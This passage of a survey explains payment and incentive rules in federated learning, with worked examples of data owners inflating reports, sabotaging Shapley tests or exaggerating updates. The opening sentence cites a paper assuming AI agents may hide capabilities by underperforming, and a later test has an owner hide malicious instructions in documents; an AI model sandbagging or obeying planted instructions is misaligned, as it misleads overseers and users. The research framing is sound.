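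*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) similarly assumes that AI agents may hide a capability by underperforming but can't necessarily fake one they lack. Faking is easier for data owners, who can report any sample count and pad their data with copies of real records.

### Cheating in the test

A server that tests data instead of trusting reports may still need the owners' help, because calculating Shapley values exactly requires training models on many combinations of data, and the owners do this training on their own machines. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how an owner can exploit this.

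In this setting, each owner's data consist of several blocks, and the server asks for models trained on different combinations of blocks. The owner can work out whether a good result for a given combination would raise or lower its own score. It secretly trains on all its data instead of the requested blocks if a good result would raise its score, and on corrupted data if a good result would lower it.

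Leave-one-out scores are especially easy to manipulate. An owner with two blocks of data can corrupt the second when the server removes the first and retrains. The model then fails, which makes the first block look indispensable.

The researchers ran 90 trials with three owners, one of whom cheated. The full model was finished before the valuation began, so the cheating changed the scores but not the model.

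| Type of federation | Cheating owner's Shapley value | Other owners' combined value |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of facts about different people or objects | +139% | −70% |
| Different facts about the same people or objects | +106% | −53% |
| Both differ | +210% | −106% |

In the last case, the honest owners' combined value became negative. False scores also led the server to choose worse data. In the first type of federation, a model trained on the two blocks with the highest Shapley values was 89.9% accurate without cheating and 83.5% accurate with it. With eight blocks, cheating lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, since the server was choosing most of the data anyway.

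A VCG payment requires a comparison with a training run that leaves out all of an owner's data, which that owner can't sabotage. But Fair-VCG also needs a quality score before it can decide what to buy, and if the server derives this score from block-by-block tests, the owner can sabotage them.

As in the experiments on false data volumes, the researchers programmed the cheating. The results show how much an owner could gain, but not how often companies or hospitals would try it.

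### Honest mistakes

An owner may also misstate its data quality by accident, because the value of its data to the model depends on other owners' data, which it hasn't seen. North Clinic can count its scans accurately, but it can't know that East holds the same ones.

Xin and colleagues distinguish owners who lie from owners whose estimates are wrong because their data change or contain errors. A payment rule that removes the reward for lying does not correct mistaken estimates.

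Mistakes in the two directions have very different consequences. Suppose B's data are really worth 32 units and cost 31.36 in total, but B isn't sure of their quality:

- If B estimates 24 units, its cost looks like 1.31 per unit. One more unit would add only 1.29 to revenue after A's and C's data, so the server rejects B. B loses its profit of 4.64, and the federation loses the same amount of surplus.
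- If B estimates 40 units, its cost looks like 0.78 per unit. The server accepts everything and pays 43.81, so B makes a profit of 12.45.

An owner that is unsure of its data quality will prefer to report the top of its plausible range, which isn't an obvious lie. Mistakes also don't average out across owners. Among equally good datasets, the overestimated ones look cheapest per unit of quality, so the server is more likely to buy them and to receive less quality than it expected.

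### What a quality report reveals

Federated learning is meant to keep owners' records private, but a detailed quality report reveals something about those records. A hospital that reports its number of scans for each diagnosis tells the server how many patients it treats for a rare disease. A competitor that obtained the report could see which departments are growing.

Shi and colleagues note that scoring owners' bids can also reveal sensitive information, and that using Shapley values to explain individual predictions could expose private features of the data. In *FedMark-FM*, owners of text collections provide summaries instead of the texts, such as a breakdown by subject, average embeddings (numbers that represent the meaning of the texts) and compact fingerprints for finding duplicates. The summaries disclose less than the texts, but they still show what a collection is about and how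 much of it overlaps with others.

Even an owner that reports nothing may reveal how much data it has, because a model changes a little with each batch of examples. Wu and colleagues divide the total change by the typical change per batch to estimate the number of batches, and therefore the number of examples. Successive changes point in different directions, so a small additional network learns to correct the estimate.

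VCG payments can leak information between owners too. Suppose A knows that revenue is 18√Q and that the server accepted everything. A receives 18 for its 17 units, which is only possible if the total is 81 units, so A can work out that B and C supplied 64. With only one other owner, A would know how much that owner had supplied.

*FedMark-FM* assumes that some owners will also exaggerate their privacy restrictions, because a server can't check what it isn't allowed to see. It therefore raises an owner's risk score, which lowers their payment, when their restrictions reduce what the server can observe without improving the model. But this could penalize even a hospital that can't legally disclose more.

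## Paying on evidence instead of self-reports

The server can base payments on something it observes, such as the model's revenue, an owner's past work or how well its uploads agree with everyone else's, instead of on what the owner says about its data quality. An owner then can't raise its pay just by claiming better data. But most of these rules offer a weaker guarantee than VCG does for costs, because under them honesty is an owner's best choice only if the other owners are honest too.

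### Waiting for the result

When B held 16 units, claimed 32 and received 36, the server calculated the payment from an expected revenue of 162. If the server waits until it has the actual revenue, that figure is 145.12. The data of A and C alone would have brought in 126, so B added 19.12. The server pays B this amount, the same as B would have received for an honest report.

Claudio Mezzetti generalized the idea in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations: Efficiency* (2004). Participants first report their private information, and the rule selects an outcome. Once the outcome has taken effect, they report what it was worth to them, and the payments depend on these later reports. Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility result does not apply, because it covers payments that depend only on the earlier reports. A server that sells the model can use its own accounts to find what the model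 was worth to it.

The clinic's scans are again worth 40 if sharp and 25 if blurred, but the server now pays whatever they turn out to be worth. A clinic with blurred scans and a cost of 30 would lose 5 by calling them sharp and selling them, while a clinic with sharp scans and a cost of 35 would gain 5 by selling. The server therefore buys scans exactly when they are worth more than the clinic's cost, but it gains nothing because it pays their full value.

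Ryan Porter, Amir Ronen and colleagues applied the approach to sellers who may fail to deliver, and who alone know how likely that is, in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design* (2008). Under their execution-contingent VCG rule, payment depends on whether the work succeeds. Suppose a usable dataset is worth 100:

- Oak Clinic would succeed with 90% probability at a cost of 30, so its expected surplus is 60.
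- Ash Clinic would succeed with 60% probability at a cost of 20, so its expected surplus is 40.

The server chooses Oak. It pays Oak 100 − 40 = 60 if the data are usable and collects 40 from Oak if they aren't. Oak receives 50 on average, a gain of 20 after its cost. If Ash falsely claims a 95% chance of success, it wins the contract, but it receives 40 after a success and owes 60 after a failure. Its true chance is 60%, so its average payment is zero and it loses its cost of 20.

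Honesty is a dominant strategy for Oak and Ash because only one of them supplies data, so a rival's false claim can't change what the winner's data are worth. When several owners supply one model, each owner's pay also depends on the others' claims. The table shows the results of three payment methods when B holds 16 units but claims 32.

| | From expected revenue | From actual revenue, trusting the claims | From each owner's measured quality |
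|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to A | 18.00 | 1.12 | 20.41 |
| Payment to B | 36.00 | 19.12 | 19.12 |
| Payment to C | 36.00 | 19.12 | 41.72 |
| Server keeps | 55.12 | 105.76 | 63.87 |

In the middle column, the server compares actual revenue with the 144 that it estimates B and C could have earned without A. A receives 1.12 for data that cost it 8.50, even though B was the one who lied. To avoid this, the server has to find out whose data fell short, for example by testing each owner's upload.

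Even with accurate tests, reporting honestly is a participant's best strategy only if the others are honest. Suppose B holds 32 units at a true cost of 1.10 each, and this time C claims 32 units but holds 16. If B reports honestly, the server buys 17.94 units from B because A and C appear to supply 49, when they really supply 33. B earns 5.33. If B understates its cost as 1.00, the server buys all 32 units, which partly replace C's missing data, and B earns 6.52.

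Paying on revenue also shifts the problem of trust from the owners' reports to the server's, since owners can't see its accounts. If the server understates revenue of 145.12 by a tenth, B's payment falls from 19.12 to 4.61. Owners may also wait years for their money and bear the risk that the model sells badly for reasons unrelated to their data.

### Deposits before training

In the vehicle auction by Tan and colleagues, each winner pays a deposit before training and receives a fixed reward after uploading its model. The deposit equals

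*best surplus without the vehicle − (its quality score − the reward) − the other vehicles' surplus.*

Suppose a vehicle has a quality score of 50 and an energy cost of 20. The other vehicles produce a surplus of 100 alongside it and could produce 115 without it. With a reward of 200, the deposit is 115 − (50 − 200) − 100 = 165. The reward minus the deposit is 35, which is the vehicle's VCG payment, and the vehicle gains 15 after its energy cost. If it drives off before uploading its model, it loses the deposit.

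However, the deposit does not deter false quality claims, because no later step checks the vehicle's reported label counts against its data. If the vehicle inflates its counts and raises its score from 50 to 90, its deposit falls to 125. It still collects 200 at the end, so its gain rises from 15 to 55.

A vehicle can gain from inflating its counts without predicting exactly which classes the server will need. When the target for a class is 100 samples, a vehicle with 50 roughly doubles its score by claiming 100.

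A test after training would close this gap. If the server measured a score of 50 instead of 90, it could hold back 40 of the reward, and the vehicle would again gain 15. But an inaccurate test would also take money from honest vehicles, and some owners may not have the cash for a deposit.

In simulations with 20 to 100 honest vehicles, random selection produced 36% to 45% of the auction's surplus, and the best alternative method produced 46% to 72%. This comparison favours the auction because surplus is calculated with the auction's own quality score, which the other methods aren't designed to maximise. The energy results are easier to interpret. In one of the two tests on handwritten digits, the auction reached 95% accuracy with 63% of the energy used by the best alternative.

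### Reputation and the newcomer problem

A server that buys data repeatedly can use each round's test results to set later payments. In RRAFL, for example, a poor record lowers an owner's pay directly. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* notes that reputation could let the server relax its checks on trusted owners, but that nobody has settled how to measure reputation fairly and robustly.

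Reputation deters cheating only if an owner has enough future profit to lose. B gained 16.88 by claiming 32 units instead of 16, and its honest profit was 3.44 per round. If the server discovers the lie after paying and then excludes B, the lie is unprofitable only if B would otherwise have sold data in at least five more rounds. Reputation doesn't deter an owner from cheating in a round it knows is the last. An owner can also build a good record with real data and start cheating when the payments are largest.

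The server has to give newcomers some starting reputation. If they start with a full score, an excluded cheat can register again under a new name. Starting them at half may keep honest newcomers away, because at a price of 1.125 per unit, an owner with 32 units and B's costs would receive 18 for data that cost it 31.36.

A trial period with small amounts is cheaper for honest newcomers. If the owner supplies 2 units per round at half pay for five rounds, it loses about 4.20 in total and recovers this in its first full round. But a cheat who can gain 16.88 from one false report could also afford the trial, so the server would need to check identities or demand a deposit large enough to cover the possible gain.

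### Paying for agreement between owners

A server without labelled test examples can't measure quality directly, but it can check whether owners' answers agree, an approach called peer prediction. Two owners who trained on real data should agree more often than they would by chance, because both have learned something about the same truth.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* turns this into a payment rule, KFCA, with two versions. In one, all owners label the same public examples, and the server doesn't need to know the right labels. In the other, the server looks at whether each owner's training pushed each number in the model up or down. Every example or number counts as one question, and the server scores an owner in four steps:

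1. It pairs the owner with one or more randomly chosen partners.
2. On a random set of questions, it awards a point whenever the owner and a partner give the same answer.
3. For each of these questions, it draws one of the owner's answers and one of the partner's answers from two other, unrelated questions. If these happen to match, it subtracts a point.
4. It averages the results.

Step 3 corrects for agreement by luck. Suppose "up" and "down" are equally common, and honest owners give the right answer 80% of the time. Two honest owners agree on 68% of shared questions, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong, and on 50% of unrelated ones. Each scores the difference, 0.18. An owner that always answers "up" agrees with an honest owner half the time in both cases and scores zero. An owner that reverses every answer agrees with an honest owner on 32% of shared questions and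 scores −0.18.

An earlier rule, Correlated Agreement, could not catch the owner that reverses its answers. Under that rule, the server estimates which pairs of answers occur together unusually often and rewards those pairs. If one owner answers 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and another reverses every answer, the only pairs are 1–0 and 0–1, so the server pays for them in full. KFCA rewards only identical answers, and the server can pay without first collecting everyone's reports.

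KFCA works if answers meet a sign condition: two owners must give the same answer more often than chance, for every possible answer, and give each pair of different answers less often than chance. With only two possible answers, this means each owner must be right more than half the time. With more answers, the condition can fail. If one honest clinic often labels a scan "cyst" when another labels it "tumour", that pair may occur more often than chance. The clinics could then earn more by agreeing to call both conditions "tumour".

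If a share λ of the other owners reverses its answers, an honest owner's score shrinks by the factor 1 − 2λ. In the example, it falls from 0.18 to 0.07 when 30% reverse their answers, reaches zero at 50%, and turns negative above that. If all owners agreed to swap the labels "cat" and "dog", they would score the same as if they were honest, and no rule that compares only their answers could detect the swap. Honesty is thus an equilibrium, and a minority can't gain by deviating from it, but it isn't a dominant strategy.

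The most extensive test used adapters, small add-ons that owners train to adapt a large language model. It covered general language, finance, medicine and programming, with two owners training in each of ten rounds. The sign condition held in every round. The table shows KFCA's scores for different kinds of behaviour.

| What the owner submitted | Score |
|---|---|
| Honest update | 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the subject |
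| Three quarters honest, the rest random | About half of the honest score |
| Half honest, the rest random | About a quarter of the honest score |
| All zeros or all random | About 0 |
| Every direction reversed | −0.37 to −0.46 |

These owners held equal shares of similar data, and the researchers always compared the cheat with an honest partner, so they did not test the honest-majority limit. In another test, they divided handwritten digits very unevenly among five owners. When the split was most uneven, the sign condition still held for all ten pairs, but the honest score dropped to 0.039. For a collection of news articles, the paper reports that the condition held only when the split was less uneven.

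KFCA has also been tested on images from a factory line that checks circuit boards. With five sites and 672 images, it gave a lower reward to one site with poor data and similar rewards to the other four. In a separate comparison with ten owners, it came closer on average to the exact Shapley values than earlier agreement rules did, and it took far less time to compute.

Paying for agreement can underpay an owner with unusual data, because nobody else's data resembles theirs. If two owners each train on a different single class, each model gives nearly the same answer to every question, and both owners score zero. The paper considers this correct, since neither can confirm the other's work, but as a price for data it could be badly wrong. West Clinic's scans of children account for 30 of the model's 70, yet nobody could confirm West's work, though North and East could confirm each other's.

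An owner can also cheat by registering under several names. This gives it partners that always agree with it, and with enough names it becomes the majority. The paper sketches a version in which a program on a blockchain pairs owners at random and pays them automatically, but it leaves resistance to false names for future work.

### Comparing data with everyone else's

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, compare the data themselves. Their method borrows from the Cramér-von Mises test, a standard way to judge whether two samples come from the same source. For data that consist of single numbers, it scores an owner as follows:

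1. The server draws one number at random from the other owners' data.
2. It calculates what share of the others' remaining data lies at or below that number.
3. It predicts this share from the owner's submission and its own prior beliefs about the data.
4. The owner's loss is the square of the prediction error, and a larger loss means less pay.

For text or images, the server first uses an existing model to turn each item into several hundred numbers. It then repeats the calculation for each of these numbers and averages the losses.

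Inventing extra records makes the prediction worse, even if they look like the real ones. Suppose records are just "yes" or "no", and the server's prior belief is worth two records of each kind. If an owner has eight "yes" and two "no" records, the server's best estimate of the "yes" share is (8 + 2)/(10 + 4) = 71%. If the owner adds ten invented records in the same proportions, the estimate becomes 18/24 = 75%. The expected error rises because the server treats the invented records as real evidence and becomes too confident.

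More real data, however, lowers the loss. If the others' comparison data contain 1,000 points, an honest owner's expected loss is at most about 0.017 when submitting 10 points and 0.002 when submitting 100. The loss always lies between 0 and 1, so a server can set payments that never exceed a fixed budget. Clinton and colleagues also describe a version without money, in which owners with better submissions receive more of the others' data.

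Honesty is an exact equilibrium if the server knows the right prior beliefs. For text and images it usually doesn't, so a simpler version makes the prediction by pooling the owner's data with some of the other owners' data. Honesty is then only approximately an equilibrium. With 1,000 points in the pool and 1,000 more for comparison, lying could lower an owner's expected loss by at most 0.0005. Both results hold only if the other owners submit real data.

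The experiments tested the simpler version on photographs of flowers and questions about articles. One owner doubled its dataset with imitations made by an image generator or a language model.

| Real items the owner holds | Loss with real data only | Loss with added fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sentences | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| 2,500 sentences | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 photographs | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |

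Three ordinary statistical tests also gave the fakes a higher loss in these experiments. But on simulated yes-or-no data, an owner could lower its loss under each test with at least one of the two kinds of faking the researchers tried. The new method penalised both kinds.

Clinton and colleagues assume that all owners draw their data from the same source. West's scans of children would therefore look much like fakes when compared with the other clinics' adult scans. The server also needs to see the data, or at least numbers calculated from them, which removes much of the reason for using federated learning. The method suits a data market better than a group of hospitals, unless the hospitals let a trusted third party do the comparison.

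### Charging for oversized updates

An owner with good data may still distort what it uploads. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows how an owner who only wants an accurate model for itself can gain by exaggerating what it uploads.

In their example, four owners want one number in the model to be as close as possible to 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the owner who wants 2 cares three times as much about errors as the others. Honest training settles on 1.25. If the owner who wants 0 triples its updates, training settles on 0.94. That owner's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the loss of the owner who wants 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

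The server observes only the updates. In each round, it charges every owner

*C × (the squared size of its update − the average squared size of the others' updates),*

where C is a constant that the server chooses. A negative charge is a payment to the owner. Suppose three owners would honestly send updates of size 1, so nobody pays anything. If one of them triples its update, it pays C × (9 − 1) = 8C, and the other two receive 4C each. The charges always sum to zero, so the server needs no subsidy and makes no profit.

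The guarantee is approximate. If the other owners are honest, an owner can gain only a little by exaggerating or adding random noise, and its most profitable distortion is also small. A larger C leaves less room for distortion but raises the charges. If the differences between owners' data stay fixed, the limit on each owner's total charge shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of owners.

In their experiments, Chakarov and colleagues combined simulated owners into three groups and let one group multiply its updates by up to three. They trained models on handwritten characters, lines from Shakespeare and tweets, with ten runs per setting. Without charges, the group clearly gained by exaggerating on the characters and Shakespeare, and gained slightly on the tweets. With sufficiently large charges, it did worse the more it exaggerated. Values of C no higher than 0.0002 were enough to have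 this effect. Exaggeration also had less effect when the server took the median of the updates instead of the average.

The charge penalises honest owners whose data produce large updates. If West's honest update has size 2 while the others' have size 1, West pays 3C for contributing something new. The rule also rewards owners who do nothing. An owner who uploads zeros while two others send updates of size 1 receives C, because the analysis assumes that owners exaggerate their updates and never shrink them. The server would need to combine the charge with a check for free-riding, such as KFCA, under which an update of zeros scores nothing.

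Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, extend the idea to networks without a server, where each owner exchanges models only with its neighbours. They first calculate how much an owner can gain by exaggerating its updates when all owners want to estimate an average. An owner that triples its updates eventually cuts its own squared error by 31% in a network of ten, and would cut it by 64% in a network of three.

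Their remedy is a system of payments between owners that sum to zero. The incentive to distort an update shrinks towards zero as training continues, so an owner's total gain from cheating stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. Chen and Wang contrast this with several earlier payment rules for federated learning, under which small gains in each round add up without limit. Training still converges to the right model even if some owners keep manipulating their updates. Experiments on handwritten characters and text from Shakespeare supported the approach.

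Both systems keep owners from steering the model, but a server that buys data would still need another rule to price each owner's data.

### Paying the lower estimate and auditing the rest

In the *FedMark-FM* market, owners sell material such as document collections, prompts and adapters. The server tests it in a secure environment without seeing it. From a sample of the tests, the server estimates each owner's Shapley value and calculates a range that should contain the true value.

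The server bases each payment on the bottom of this range. If it estimates that two owners' data is worth 10 each, with ranges of 9 to 11 and 4 to 16, it calculates their payments from 9 and 4. An owner therefore can't profit from a lucky test result or from making its data hard to evaluate. The server then deducts penalties for signs of copying, false names, poisoned data, inflated costs and exaggerated privacy limits, and scales the payments to fit its budget. It audits the riskiest payments and keeps a record that owners can use to dispute their payments.

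This only works if the ranges are narrow. The paper's method produced ranges with an average width of 0.0141, and the true values never fell below them in the tests. A simpler method gave an average width of 0.33. If an owner's estimated value is 0.05 and sits in the middle of the range, the lower limit is about 0.04 with the narrow range and below zero with the wide one. The rule can still underpay owners of rare data, because rare data is harder to value from a few tests.

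In a test where one owner hid malicious instructions in its documents, the market chose no dishonest owners. Its answers were 7.5 to 8.1 percentage points more accurate than those of markets that chose owners by data volume, leave-one-out scores or ordinary Shapley values.

The market can also divide credit according to the order in which a system uses the material. Suppose a document collection and the adapter that helps the model use it are worth 100 together and nothing apart. The ordinary Shapley value gives each owner 50. The ordered version always adds the documents first, when they contribute nothing, so the adapter's owner gets the full 100. In an experiment, the ordered version changed about a third of the chosen owners without a measurable change in accuracy, so the choice between the two methods is about who deserves the money.

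FedMark-FM uses penalties, audits and disputes to keep owners honest, and is meant for cases where the server can't observe everything. The paper reports that VCG, its reference point, achieves higher utility under full observation. A server that can measure the owners' data well would therefore do better to use those measurements in a VCG payment than to switch to FedMark-FM.

### What each remedy needs

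| Remedy | What the server needs | When honesty is best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment after the result | Actual revenue and a test of each owner's data | If the others are honest, or always if there is only one supplier | Revenue comes late, or the server understates it |
| Deposits, as in the auction by Tan and colleagues | Cash from owners and a later quality test | Always for costs, but for quality only with an accurate test | Without a test, claiming more quality lowers the deposit |
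| Reputation | Many rounds and verified identities | If future profits exceed the gain from one lie | Last rounds, newcomers and new names |
| Agreement between owners (KFCA) | Answers to the same questions and overlapping data | If most of the others are honest | Rare data, false names and groups that collude |
| Comparison of data by Clinton and colleagues | The data, or numbers calculated from them | If the others are honest, and only approximately without known prior beliefs | Private data, and owners with different kinds of data |
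| Charges on updates by Chakarov and colleagues | The size of every update | Approximately, if the others are honest | Rewards empty updates and charges owners with unusual data |
| Payments between neighbours by Chen and Wang | No server, only exchanges between neighbours | Approximately, with a fixed limit on the total gain from cheating | Does not set a price for data |
| Lower-bound payments with audits (*FedMark-FM*) | Secure tests, fingerprints and auditors | If penalties and audits outweigh the gain from cheating | Underpays data that are hard to value, and VCG does better with full information |
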